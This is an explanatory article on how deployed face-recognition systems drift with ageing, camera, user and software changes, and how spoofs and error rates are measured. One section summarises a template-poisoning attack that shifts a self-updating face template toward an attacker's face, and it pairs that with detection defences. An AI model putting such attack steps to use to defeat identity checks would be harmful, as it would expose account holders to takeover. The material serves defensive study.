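# Detecting model drift and spoofing attacks in deployed face recognition

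## How a face-recognition pipeline decides, and how its errors are counted

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to judge whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock a phone, verify their identity to a bank with a selfie or pass through a passport gate, and casinos and police forces use it to look for people on a list. Installers usually tune a system once, for the faces, cameras and software in use at the time, and it then runs for years. During those years, the enrolled people age, the cameras and software change, and fraudsters try to fool the system with printed photos, tablets and silicone masks. Engineers call it drift when a change after deployment alters the system's scores or error rates. A presentation attack, or spoof, is an attempt to mislead the system by showing the camera an object or an altered face.

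Model drift and spoofing are hard for operators to notice because they rarely learn who was actually in front of the camera. A gate records the same log entry whether it admits the right traveller or the wrong one.

Face-recognition systems can do one-to-one verification, one-to-many search, or both. In verification, a person claims an identity, and the system compares the new image with a single template, the stored numerical description of the enrolled face. Phone unlock, bank selfies and passport gates work this way. In search, the system compares the new image with every template in a database, without a claimed identity, as a watchlist camera does. A German test centre used both. In *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) had volunteers check in at a kiosk that searched the whole reference database. The kiosk then wrote the matching person's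 reference photo to a smartcard, which the volunteer used like a passport at an experimental border gate that compared their face with that photo.

### One image through the pipeline

A camera turns light into pixels. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) puts a surveillance scene at about two million pixel values. An ordinary image file does not record whether the light came from skin, paper or a screen, and in an injection attack the false image never passes through the lens. A smeared lens or heavier compression does not trigger an alert either.

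A face detector, usually a neural network, takes the image and returns a box around the face and five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose, and the corners of the mouth). It is obvious when the detector finds no face, but easy to miss when it boxes a bystander or a poster, or places landmarks a few pixels off. *CipherFace* (2025), a proposal for matching encrypted faces, cites research in which detection accounts for up to 42% of overall performance and alignment for another 6%. These figures are second-hand and surely depend on which detectors the researchers compared, but they suggest that a good deal of accuracy depends on the steps before the matching network runs.

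Alignment rotates, scales and shifts the face until the landmarks sit at fixed positions, then crops it, typically to 112 × 112 pixels. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), a study of privacy tools, measures the effect of skipping this step. It tested four recognition networks with match thresholds that research code has copied since 2021, which are meant to accept 1% of pairs of different people. The networks accepted 0.79% to 2.04% of these pairs when the faces were aligned, and 2.32% to 5.36% when whole photographs were merely resized. Whole photographs share backgrounds and framing, so strangers come out more alike. The mistake doesn't cause a crash, because the network accepts an unaligned picture and returns the usual quantity of numbers. Parlayıcı and colleagues know of no deployed system that skips alignment, so this is an error of research code, but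 a faulty update could plausibly introduce it into a live system.

Many systems then check image quality. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) says such checks measure resolution, lighting, blur and noise and, for faces, also pose and anything covering part of the face. The check produces a score, and if the score is below a set limit, the system asks for another picture. A check that is too lax passes bad images to the matcher, where they cause unexplained rejections. Quality checks also don't stop fakes. Samples from artefacts can have better quality than samples from real people, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the international standard for testing spoof detectors.

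Presentation attack detection (PAD), also known as liveness detection, is the stage meant to catch fakes. It takes the image or a short video, sometimes with data from extra sensors, and returns a score for how much the presentation resembles an attack. Some systems run it before matching and others run it alongside. When PAD misses an attack, it records the attack as an honest presentation, so the record looks like any other. Descriptions of face recognition often omit this stage. For example, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) lists six stages, from input image to face matching, and does not include PAD.

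Next, a neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) arranged so that images of the same person lie close together. The network produces an embedding for any input, even a blurred cheek or a patch of wall, and the embedding itself doesn't show whether the input was a usable face.

Comparison reduces two embeddings to one comparison score. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for a new embedding x and a template y is

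S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two embeddings entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, with two-number embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Some systems compute a distance instead, where a small value means a match. Neither method detects a template stored under the wrong name.

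Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the faces match. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for searching live camera feeds, declares a match above 0.35, a value its designers found by experiment. That threshold doesn't carry over to other pipelines. When Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated thresholds on aligned faces for the same 1% error, one network needed 0.179 and another 0.467, so a score of 0.35 would be a match on the first and a rejection on the second. The appropriate threshold also depends on the type of image, so *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), a test of eight recognition systems, set separate thresholds for passport photos, CCTV stills, video and a fourth class of image.

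### Counting the matcher's errors

A mated comparison is between two images of the same person, and a non-mated comparison is between images of two different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated comparisons that score below it.

In this invented example, ten mated comparisons have scores of 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52, 0.46, 0.38 and 0.29, and ten non-mated comparisons have scores of 0.42, 0.33, 0.27, 0.21, 0.18, 0.12, 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 and −0.04. The table shows which scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold as it moves.

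| Threshold | Non-mated scores above it | FMR | Mated scores below it | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.42 | 30% | none | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0.42 | 10% | 0.29 | 10% |
| 0.45 | none | 0% | 0.29, 0.38 | 20% |
| 0.55 | none | 0% | 0.29, 0.38, 0.46, 0.52 | 40% |

No threshold eliminates both false matches and false non-matches, because the lowest mated scores overlap with the highest non-mated ones. Only a better network or better images can separate the two groups of scores.

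Real systems work at far lower false match rates than these. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tightened the FMR required by its authentication guidance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. By a statistical rule of thumb, a tester needs about 30,000 independent non-mated comparisons with no false matches to claim 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A set of 500 photographs yields 124,750 pairs, but, as Parlayıcı and colleagues point out, those pairs are not independent.

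FMR and FNMR cover only comparisons that took place. Sometimes the system gets no usable template out of an image at all, and the share of such cases is the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA). What users experience combines these rates, and Schulz and colleagues give the link:

false acceptance rate = (1 − FTA) × FMR

false rejection rate = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

If FTA is 2%, FMR is 0.1% and FNMR is 3%, the system wrongly accepts 0.098% of impostors and wrongly rejects 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.94% of honest users. Suppose the operator then makes the quality check stricter, which raises FTA to 5% and cuts FNMR to 1%. False rejection rises to 5.95%, but an operator who monitors only FNMR will see an improvement.

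The formulas describe a single attempt. Allowing three attempts roughly triples an impostor's chance of being accepted, to about 0.29% in the first example. It also reduces false rejections, but not to the roughly 0.01% that independent attempts would give, because the beard or bad light that spoiled the first picture is still there for the second.

One-to-many search has its own two error rates. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021) defines the false-positive identification rate as the share of searches by people not in the database that still return someone, and the false-negative identification rate as the share of searches by enrolled people that fail to return the right entry. Both depend on the size of the database, so a threshold that is strict for a phone is far too loose for a watchlist. If comparisons were independent, an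 FMR of 1 in 10,000 against 10,000 templates would produce at least one wrong candidate in about 63% of searches by people not in the database.

### Why an accurate matcher accepts a photo

None of these rates measures how often the system accepts a photograph of the right person. Testers estimate FMR from pairs of different people who make no effort to look alike, and the 2021 ISO/IEC standard explicitly excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system. A printed photo of the account holder is in effect a mated comparison, so a high score is the matcher's correct output. Training may make the problem worse, because developers want an embedding that ignores poor light, odd cameras and faded colours, and a network that tolerates all that will probably tolerate a decent print. Raising the threshold helps little, since it locks out the owner along with the photo.

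ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". A bona fide presentation is one without that goal. The definition depends on intent, which presentation attack detection (PAD) cannot infer, according to a note in the standard. For example, people routinely wear surgical masks in hospitals, but NIST's 2023 evaluation of spoof detectors counted ordinary protective masks among its attacks.

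Attackers attempt either impersonation or evasion. In impersonation, they try to be recognised as someone else, to unlock that person's phone or reach their bank account. In evasion, they try not to be recognised as themselves, to get past a watchlist or enrol a second time under a new name. An impersonator needs a score above the threshold and an evader needs one below it, so raising the threshold to keep impostors out makes evasion easier. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, the NIST evaluation just mentioned, had developers build a separate detection function for each aim. They also reused the impersonation attacks in the evasion test, since a person who passes for someone else has also avoided being recognised.

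PAD has two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that PAD accepts as bona fide. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of honest presentations that it flags as attacks. With a PAD score that rises as the image looks more like an attack, and a threshold T:

APCER(T) = attack scores below T / all attack presentations

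BPCER(T) = bona fide scores at or above T / all bona fide presentations

Raising T lets more attacks through and wrongly flags fewer honest users. Ngan and colleagues describe two sensible ways to choose it. An airport gate handles large numbers of presumably honest travellers, so its operator might fix BPCER at 1% and accept whatever APCER results. A bank that could lose money on each missed fraud would fix APCER at 1% and accept more false alarms. Even a BPCER of 1% is a burden when attacks are rare. With 50,000 honest travellers a day, it means 500 false alarms. If the gate also catches five out of five attackers that day, 99% of its alarms are still false.

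False alarms also increase the share of honest users who are rejected. If the errors are independent and every flagged attempt is refused, that share is 1 − (1 − FTA) × (1 − BPCER) × (1 − FNMR). With the earlier rates of 2% and 3% and a BPCER of 1%, it is 5.9%.

ISO/IEC requires testers to compute APCER separately for each species of attack instrument, meaning all the instruments made by one recipe, because an overall rate can hide a complete failure on one species. In the standard's example, one system catches 90% of attacks across ten species and another catches 85%, but the first stops nine species completely and never stops the tenth. An attacker who learns of the tenth gets in every time. For the whole system, including the matcher, the standard also defines the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of impersonation attacks of one species that end in acceptance.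 If PAD passes 5% of printed photos and the matcher then accepts 90% of those, the rate is 4.5%.

### Two kinds of drift

In the first kind of drift, the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a new camera produces grainier images, and a traveller who used to score 0.46 against her passport photo now scores 0.38. The comparison is still mated, since she is the same person, but the gate now rejects her because its threshold is 0.45. Machine-learning engineers call this data drift or covariate shift.

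In the second kind, concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. Suppose a PAD network has learned that a certain skin texture under natural shading indicates an honest user, as it did throughout its training data. Then someone makes a mask with that texture. Images with that texture are no longer safe to accept, but the detector scores them as it did before.

The two can overlap, because a new mask may also look unlike anything in the training data, which means the inputs have changed too. The difference matters a great deal to an operator without labels. Shifted inputs leave traces in the images and scores that software can monitor. A mask that the detector cannot tell from skin may leave no traces, and the operator then finds out from a fraud complaint or a deliberate test.

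The ISO/IEC testing standard allows for both kinds of drift. It says that error rates measured on one set of attack instruments cannot be assumed to hold for another, and that even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier PAD measurements useless. The matcher is mostly exposed to the first kind of drift, because the correct result for two images of the same person is still a match, however much the face has changed between them.

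## How ageing lowers the match with an enrolled photo

A template records a face as it was on one day, but the face keeps changing. People develop wrinkles, gain or lose weight, and grow or shave off beards. These changes move each new embedding a little further from the stored one, so mated scores tend to fall as the template gets older. An operator can ask people to face the camera or stand in better light, but can do nothing about ageing at the moment of capture, as Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain note in *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (2017). When ageing causes an error, the system usually rejects the right person rather than accepting a stranger, because the owner now looks less like the template but strangers look no more like it than before.

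### Averages and the low tail

The average score is a poor guide to how many people the system will reject. Suppose a matcher's mated scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is then 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and about 0.6% of mated comparisons fall below it. If ageing lowers every score by 0.04, the mean drops by only 6%, but the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises to 2.3%. A further drop of 0.04 raises it to 6.7%. With the same threshold and standard deviation, a better matcher with a mean of 0.82 would have an FNMR of only about 0.1% after the same total drop of 0.08.

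People also age at different rates. Deb and colleagues studied 147,784 police photographs of 18,007 people whom officers in Pinellas County, Florida, had booked repeatedly, over 8.5 years on average. They compared each person's first photo with the later ones and fitted a model that gives everyone their own trend line:

score = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) × years + e

Here a and b are the average starting score and average yearly change, aᵢ and bᵢ are person i's departures from those averages, and e is the scatter of single photos around that person's line. Scores are in units of the standard deviation of all mated scores. For a leading commercial matcher, b was −0.143 a year, and the yearly change varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.06. On this model, someone whose score falls two standard deviations faster than average loses about 2.6 units in ten years, compared with about 0.2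 for someone whose score falls two standard deviations slower. People whose scores fall quickly or were low from the start reach the threshold first.

In the same study, the new version of the matcher tolerated ageing for longer than an older version because it started with a larger margin. The old version's scores fell slightly more slowly, by 0.136 units a year. But under the model, 99% of people stayed above the threshold for only 6.5 years with the old version, compared with 10.5 years with the new one, both at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%. The new version separated mated from non-mated scores better, so its threshold could be lower (0.49 instead of 0.53), and its mated scores were also higher.

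These durations are somewhat optimistic, because the 99% refers to people's trend lines and leaves out the scatter of single photos around them. That scatter had a standard deviation of 0.54 units, equal to the average decline over nearly four years of ageing. A person whose trend line is still well above the threshold will therefore sometimes fail to match on a poor photo.

### Three years at a German test centre

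Police photos come at irregular intervals and under varying conditions. Schulz and colleagues wanted a controlled series, so the German test centre enrolled 492 people, mostly from the surrounding university campus, and photographed them repeatedly in a studio with fixed lighting and 13 cameras. Between June 2022 and February 2025 they collected 2,476 usable frontal images with neutral expressions and no glasses. They ran two commercial matchers and three open-source ones (ArcFace, AdaFace and DLIB) on these images.

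The high quality of these pictures made matching easy. On a scale from 0 to 1, one commercial matcher gave mated comparisons an average score of 0.989 and non-mated ones 0.055. At a threshold of 0.755, which Schulz and colleagues consider realistic for practical use, it made no false rejections in 41,600 mated comparisons and 24 false matches, all between identical twins, in about 6.1 million non-mated comparisons. DLIB did worse, with 10 false rejections at its own threshold, and it failed to produce a template from 1.6% of the images.

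To measure ageing, the researchers compared each later image with the person's first one and calculated how far the score lay below a baseline. For the same commercial matcher they found:

| Year after enrolment | Comparisons | Mean change in score | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,333 | −0.0093 | −0.0652 |
| Second | 475 | −0.0149 | −0.0691 |
| Third | 264 | −0.0155 | −0.0543 |

The baseline is a perfect match because it compares the first image with itself. Any second photo scores lower, even one taken five minutes later, because the head or mouth has moved. The first-year drop of 0.0093 therefore includes ordinary variation between photos, and the study gives no way to separate that variation from ageing.

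The fall from the first year to the third, 0.0062, is a better measure but is probably still too large. At least a quarter of the first-year changes are exactly zero, while no change in the later years is smaller than 0.0059. The zeros almost certainly come from comparing first images with themselves. Without them, the first-year mean would be −0.0124 or lower, and the decline over the next two years would shrink to about 0.003. This fits the researchers' observation that scores fluctuated more between days than over the whole period.

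The scores reported by Schulz and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the rate of decline "aligns closely" with the European Union's renewal guidelines for identity cards. The average third-year score was still about 0.23 above the threshold of 0.755, and even the largest drop in the table left a score of about 0.93. If the mean kept falling by 0.0062 every two years, it would take more than 70 years to reach the threshold. Under three years of data is too little for a reliable forecast that long, but nothing in the data suggests renewal after five or ten years either. Scores from the open-source matchers declined faster, though the researchers caution that changes on different matchers' scales aren't directly comparable.

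The trend is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers fitted one straight line to all the comparisons together, as if everyone aged alike, and repeated photos of one person aren't independent. This also gives a volunteer who came twenty times more weight than one who came twice. The 264 comparisons in the third year come only from people who were still taking part, so if volunteers with less stable scores left earlier, the real decline is steeper. A model with individual trend lines, like the one for the police photos, would deal with much of this.

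The study shows that three years of ageing lower the match with an enrolled photo far less than a badly placed camera does. The studio took all 13 pictures in the same session, so ageing did not affect the comparison between the frontal image and the angled ones.

| Camera position | Mean score | No template produced | Scores below 0.755 | False rejections in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° in any direction | 0.995 | 0–0.20% | 0 | 0–0.20% |
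| 45° to either side | 0.976–0.978 | 1.01–1.25% | 0–1 | 1.01–1.29% |
| 45° above the face | 0.939 | 6.38% | 23 | 7.31% |
| 45° below the face | 0.891 | 11.55% | 138 | 17.12% |

Placing the camera below the face lowered the mean score by about 0.11, seven times the third-year drop. Two thirds of that camera's rejections were failures to acquire, which don't appear in comparison scores. If a gate starts rejecting more people a few years after installation, a tilted or replaced camera is a more likely cause than the travellers' ageing.

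### Ten years and more

Studies of longer gaps find that ageing causes rejections. Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain did the first large statistical analysis, using the Florida photos and a second police collection with 5,636 people. With the matchers of the time and an FMR of 0.01%, 99% of people stayed above the threshold for 6.5 years in one collection and 5.5 in the other. At a looser FMR of 0.1%, they stayed above it for 8.5 and 8 years. Deb and colleagues later got their figure of 10.5 years by repeating this work with a newer matcher.

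Deb and colleagues also tested a second commercial matcher on photos from the Michigan State Police. In their basic model, the scores of 1% of people fell below the threshold after 5.5 years. When they accounted for image quality and assumed average photos throughout, this took 8.5 years. Poor photos can easily be mistaken for ageing, so an operator who sees old templates failing should check whether the enrolment photos were bad to begin with.

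In a much larger NIST test, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million photos taken up to 18 years later. The more accurate algorithms missed fewer people after 18 years than mid-ranking ones did after four. For every algorithm tested, up to 18 years of ageing raised the miss rate considerably more than enlarging the database to 12 million people did.

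Algorithms have improved since then, but in *Face Recognition*, a talk from June 2026, NIST's Grother still lists long-term ageing as a cause of the remaining errors, along with very poor image quality, children and injury. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Grother also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million people, and ten current algorithms found it when searching with photos of him taken as late as 2021. He says that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time if, among other conditions, the enrolled photo is "not more than X years old", but he doesn't specify X. Biometric Update reports that NIST plans to extend the gaps between photos in its tests from 10 and 12 years to 20, which should help to determine X.

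Police in London have already made a match over a longer gap than that. *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that live cameras in Croydon picked out a 36-year-old woman from a photo taken in 2004, when she was a teenager. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which Norwegian researchers artificially aged 50,000 computer-generated faces and found that open-source software had almost no chance of a match after 20 years. Neither result gives an error rate for real people. Artificial ageing may exaggerate or distort the changes, and the arrest is a single success, and nobody knows how many people with equally old watchlist photos the same cameras missed.

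Some identity cards store a much shorter template, a string of 64 or 128 bits (ones and zeros), because it takes up little space and a chip can compare it quickly. The comparison counts the positions where two strings differ, called the Hamming distance, so a higher number means a worse match. Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, measured how this distance grows with age in 566 people from AgeDB, a public collection of photos with known ages. They fitted a straight line of distance against age gap for each person. The median slope was 1.36 bits per decade for 64-bit templates and 2.57 for 128-bit ones.

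Ganmati and colleagues infer that shorter templates are more stable, but the difference arises mostly because they measure drift in bits. Both the 64-bit and 128-bit templates change by about 2% of their length per decade. Unrelated 128-bit strings also differ in twice as many positions as unrelated 64-bit ones, so an operator would normally allow twice the distance. The slopes may also include effects of changing cameras and photographic styles, since AgeDB is not a controlled series. The paper's accuracy figures are harder to use. At an FMR of 1%, they have the matcher accepting fewer than 1% of mated pairs, which is worse than accepting people at random. The highest error rates are also in the youngest group in the figures but in the oldest group in the text. The study is decent evidence that such templates drift slowly for a typical person, but it provides little information about how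 many people end up rejected.

### Children and infants

Children's faces change much faster because the bones are still growing. Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers (2024), in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age*, photographed 330 American schoolchildren aged 3 to 18 every six months for up to eight years. At an FMR of 0.1%, the open-source matcher MagFace rejected 1.5% of mated comparisons up to two years after enrolment, 4.3% after 2.5 to 4 years, 12.8% after 4.5 to 6 years and 28.7% after 6.5 to 8 years. The rate roughly tripled twice and then more than doubled, as one would expect when the bulk of the scores approaches a fixed threshold.

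The last figure is based on few children. It is the unweighted average of five age groups, one of which had only four children left at that gap. Weighting the groups by size hardly changes the figure (28.1%), but the differences between groups are unreliable. The rejection rate was 19.8% for children enrolled at 5.5 to 7 and 34.4% for those enrolled at 7.5 to 9, with no obvious biological reason for the difference. The confidence intervals don't capture this uncertainty, because the interval for the group of four is under six percentage points wide, too narrow to reflect how much children differ.

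In *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition*, Deb, Nain and Jain (2017) fitted a trend line for each of 919 children and found that match scores fell by 0.22 to 0.24 standard deviations a year, about twice the adult rate of 0.10 to 0.14. At an FMR of 0.1%, their best combination of matchers accepted 90% of mated comparisons after one year and 73% after three. Some of the weakness came from training on adult faces. When they trained one matcher further on photos of other children, its acceptance rate at an FMR of 0.01% rose from 44% to 58%.

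Face recognition usually fails to match a baby to a photo taken even a few months earlier. Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026) photographed 30 children under three in seven sessions over two years for *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*. When both photos came from the same session, all four matchers accepted more than 90% of comparisons between photos of the same child at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. For babies enrolled before six months, the best matcher accepted 31% within four months of the first session and 15% after 20 to 24 months. For children enrolled between two and a half and three years, it accepted 65% and 51% over the same intervals. Crying and turning away account for some of the failed matches, since the researchers took the pictures quickly and under natural conditions.

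Hossain and colleagues also trained a network to keep the information that identifies a child and discard whatever reveals which session a picture came from. This raised the 51% to 64%, but they tested it on six children, a fifth of the total, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### Replacing the template

The simplest remedy is to take a new photo on a schedule, as passport offices do at renewal. Grother and colleagues consider it the only way to mitigate ageing. At the average rate in the Florida photos, a person's match score falls by roughly 1.4 standard deviations in ten years, so a five-year schedule limits the drop to about 0.7. For the invented matcher with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, the FNMR just before renewal would then be about 4%, compared with 14% after ten years. For a matcher with a margin of four, it would fall from about 0.5% to 0.05%, and the operator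 may reasonably decide that calling everyone back isn't worth it.

The renewal interval should therefore depend on the matcher's margin and the users' ages. With the matcher that Singh and colleagues tested, an operator who wants to reject fewer than 5% of children would have to renew their photos about every four years. No practical interval would be short enough for babies.

Operators have two options that are cheaper than taking new photos. They can lower the threshold for old templates, which lets the owners back in but also admits more strangers. Or they can install a better matcher and compute new templates from the old photos, if they kept them. In the Florida data, a new version of the same product kept old photos usable for four more years, although changing software also shifts error rates.

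Re-enrolment also creates an opening for fraud, because the system will then treat whoever was photographed as the account holder. Accepting the new photo without any check lets a stranger take over the account, but requiring it to match the old template rejects the people whose faces have changed most. The operator can avoid both problems by having staff inspect an identity document, or by using some other proof of identity that doesn't rely on the old face photo.

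### Templates that update themselves

Some systems avoid the appointment by learning from everyday use. After a successful match, the software either stores the new embedding beside the old ones or blends it into the template:

new template = (1 − w) × old template + w × new embedding

With w = 0.1, each accepted image contributes a tenth of the updated template. A phone that scans its owner's face every day can follow years of ageing gradually. Designers can restrict updates to matches well above the ordinary threshold to keep out doubtful images. But the people who most need updates, such as those who use the system once a year or whose faces change quickly after an illness, may score too low to trigger one.

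A more serious problem is that the system treats its own decision as proof of identity, so if it wrongly accepts someone, it also updates the template with that person's face. This can happen without any bad intent. Identical twins in the German study scored 0.964 against each other on average, so if one twin borrowed the other's phone, almost any update rule would blend the borrower's face into the template.

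Wrong updates can move the owner's template close enough to an impostor's face to let the impostor in, and the owner may not notice. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings. Suppose the template and the impostor's face are 60° apart. The impostor scores 0.50 and is rejected, because the threshold is 0.70. If wrong updates move the template 15° towards the impostor, the angle falls to 45°, and the impostor scores 0.71 and is accepted. The owner is now 15° from the template but still scores 0.97, well above the threshold.

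Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can deliberately shift the owner's stored template towards the attacker's own face. The attacker submits a series of images that change step by step from the owner's face to the attacker's, and the system updates the template with each image it accepts. In tests on face-recognition networks that the attacker knew in full, this succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten submissions. Few real attackers would know a system that well, so the success rate in practice is probably lower. The researchers designed the series to cause as few rejections as possible, so an alarm for repeated failed attempts might not go off.

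They also propose detecting poisoned updates by their direction. Genuine updates vary in direction because lighting and hair change from day to day, whereas poisoned updates keep moving the template the same way. An operator can measure this by treating each update as a vector from the old template to the new one and taking the cosine between successive vectors. Values that stay close to 1 are suspicious. Real ageing also has a consistent direction, but it takes years to move the template as far as the attack does in a few submissions, so the check should consider speed as well as direction.

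A simpler safeguard is to keep the original template and limit how far the updated one may move from it. In the example above, a limit of 10° would leave the impostor at least 50° away, with a score of at most 0.64, so the system would still reject them. But once the template has moved 10°, it can't adapt any further to the owner's ageing, and the operator has to ask for a new photo.

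## How changes in cameras, users, databases and software shift error rates

Ageing changes one face at a time and mostly causes false rejections. A new camera or a software update can shift everyone's scores at once, and some of these changes cause false matches rather than false rejections. A growing database produces more false matches even if the matcher and the images stay the same.

### Cameras, lighting and face coverings

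Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur and compression. For pose, his slides give 8° of sideways tilt and 5° of turning or nodding. The best current algorithms tolerate much larger angles. The ten that found his 2004 portrait among 12 million people also found it from a full-profile photo. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the leaders' scores on mature benchmarks are converging and that they now compete on difficult capture, among other things. But a gate installed years ago may still run a network with a much narrower envelope.

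When capture gets worse, the false non-match rate (FNMR) usually rises immediately. In the earlier ageing example, a drop of 0.08 in every score raised the FNMR from 0.6% to 6.7%, and a worse camera can cause the same drop. If an airport fits this camera to one gate in ten, the average FNMR over all its gates rises only from 0.6% to 1.2%, which staff could easily mistake for normal weekly variation. Camera position matters too, as the low camera at the German test centre showed.

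The false match rate (FMR) can rise too. Grother shows that faces only about 32 pixels across can produce high similarity scores between different people, and that FMR rises along with FNMR as the head turns to the side. This is probably because the network has little detail left to distinguish people, so it represents different blurred faces similarly. Moving a camera further away, or compressing the video more to save bandwidth, may therefore increase both false matches and false rejections.

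Grother advises keeping such images out of the network. A quality check can do this, but *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that poor quality scores don't always predict matching failures, as shown in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. After a camera change, a strict quality limit set before the change could reject many images that the matcher would have handled.

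A change of phone seems to affect error rates less than one might expect, at least for good systems. The Department of Homeland Security tests software that matches a selfie to the photo on an identity document. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that the better systems in a 2024 round performed consistently across phones. The next round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three of the 16 systems had an FNMR above 50%. A few systems struggled on all three phones, which suggests a software problem, and a scientist at the test facility suggested configuration or image processing as the cause. All three phones came out in 2022, though, so the rally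 doesn't show how the systems would perform with newer cameras.

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a much more abrupt change, because within weeks a large share of the people in front of cameras had covered half their faces. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, measured the effect on algorithms from before the pandemic. They applied masks digitally to photos and compared them with unmasked photos of the same people. Leading algorithms normally reject well under 1% of good photos. With masks, even the best of the 89 algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%, according to Help Net Security's *How well do face recognition algorithms identify people wearing masks?*

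What an operator sees depends on how many people wear masks. If m is that share, the overall rate is

FNMR = (1 − m) × FNMR without masks + m × FNMR with masks

If 40% of people wear masks and the false non-match rate (FNMR) for uncovered faces is 0.5%, the overall FNMR is 2.3% when the matcher rejects 5% of masked faces and 20.3% when it rejects half of them.

Vision Systems Design's *Face recognition algorithms fail in the post COVID 19 world* reports that wide masks caused twice as many false rejections as rounder ones, and black masks caused more than light blue ones. Some algorithms couldn't find a face at all, which counts as a failure to acquire. A second attempt with the mask on doesn't help.

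False matches declined modestly, and NIST concluded that masks do not undermine this aspect of security. That conclusion holds for a gate, where a failed match sends an honest traveller to a staffed desk, but with a watchlist, a failed match means the system has missed someone on the list.

Developers responded quickly, and by November 2020 *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) had results for 65 newer algorithms on the same 6.2 million images. Some developers had cut their error rates by as much as a factor of ten, according to iHLS's *New Algorithms Better in Masked Face Recognition*. The average improvement was only about a quarter, and accuracy was still well below that for uncovered faces, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. NIST didn't know which algorithms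 were designed with masks in mind, so some of the gain may be ordinary progress. Digital masks don't slip or cast shadows, so error rates at real gates may have been different. The new algorithms helped only the operators who installed them, and upgrading also causes drift.

### A changing mix of users

An operator sets a threshold to get a certain FMR, but that rate is an average over the pairs of people in the test. Two different people are more likely to score above the threshold if they are of the same sex and similar in age and ancestry. If the users change, the FMR can change even if the software, cameras and threshold stay the same.

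FMR can differ greatly between demographic groups. Grother gives figures for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, using one threshold for everybody and a nominal FMR of about 1 in 33,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. If a bank tuned this algorithm on young men and later signed up pensioners, its FMR would rise as the new customers joined, without anything unusual appearing in its logs.

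NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes group differences in the two error rates to different causes. False rejections depend strongly on image quality, so poor photography can create a difference between groups. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. Better lighting or an adjustable camera can fix much of this. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photos, because the algorithm gives some groups consistently higher scores. This can happen when the training data has too few faces from a group, and an operator can't correct it with better lighting.

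Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic disparities persist in NIST's September 2026 results, while the top rankings have changed. An operator should therefore check the figures for the exact version it runs, since a vendor's reputation from two years ago is a poor guide to them.

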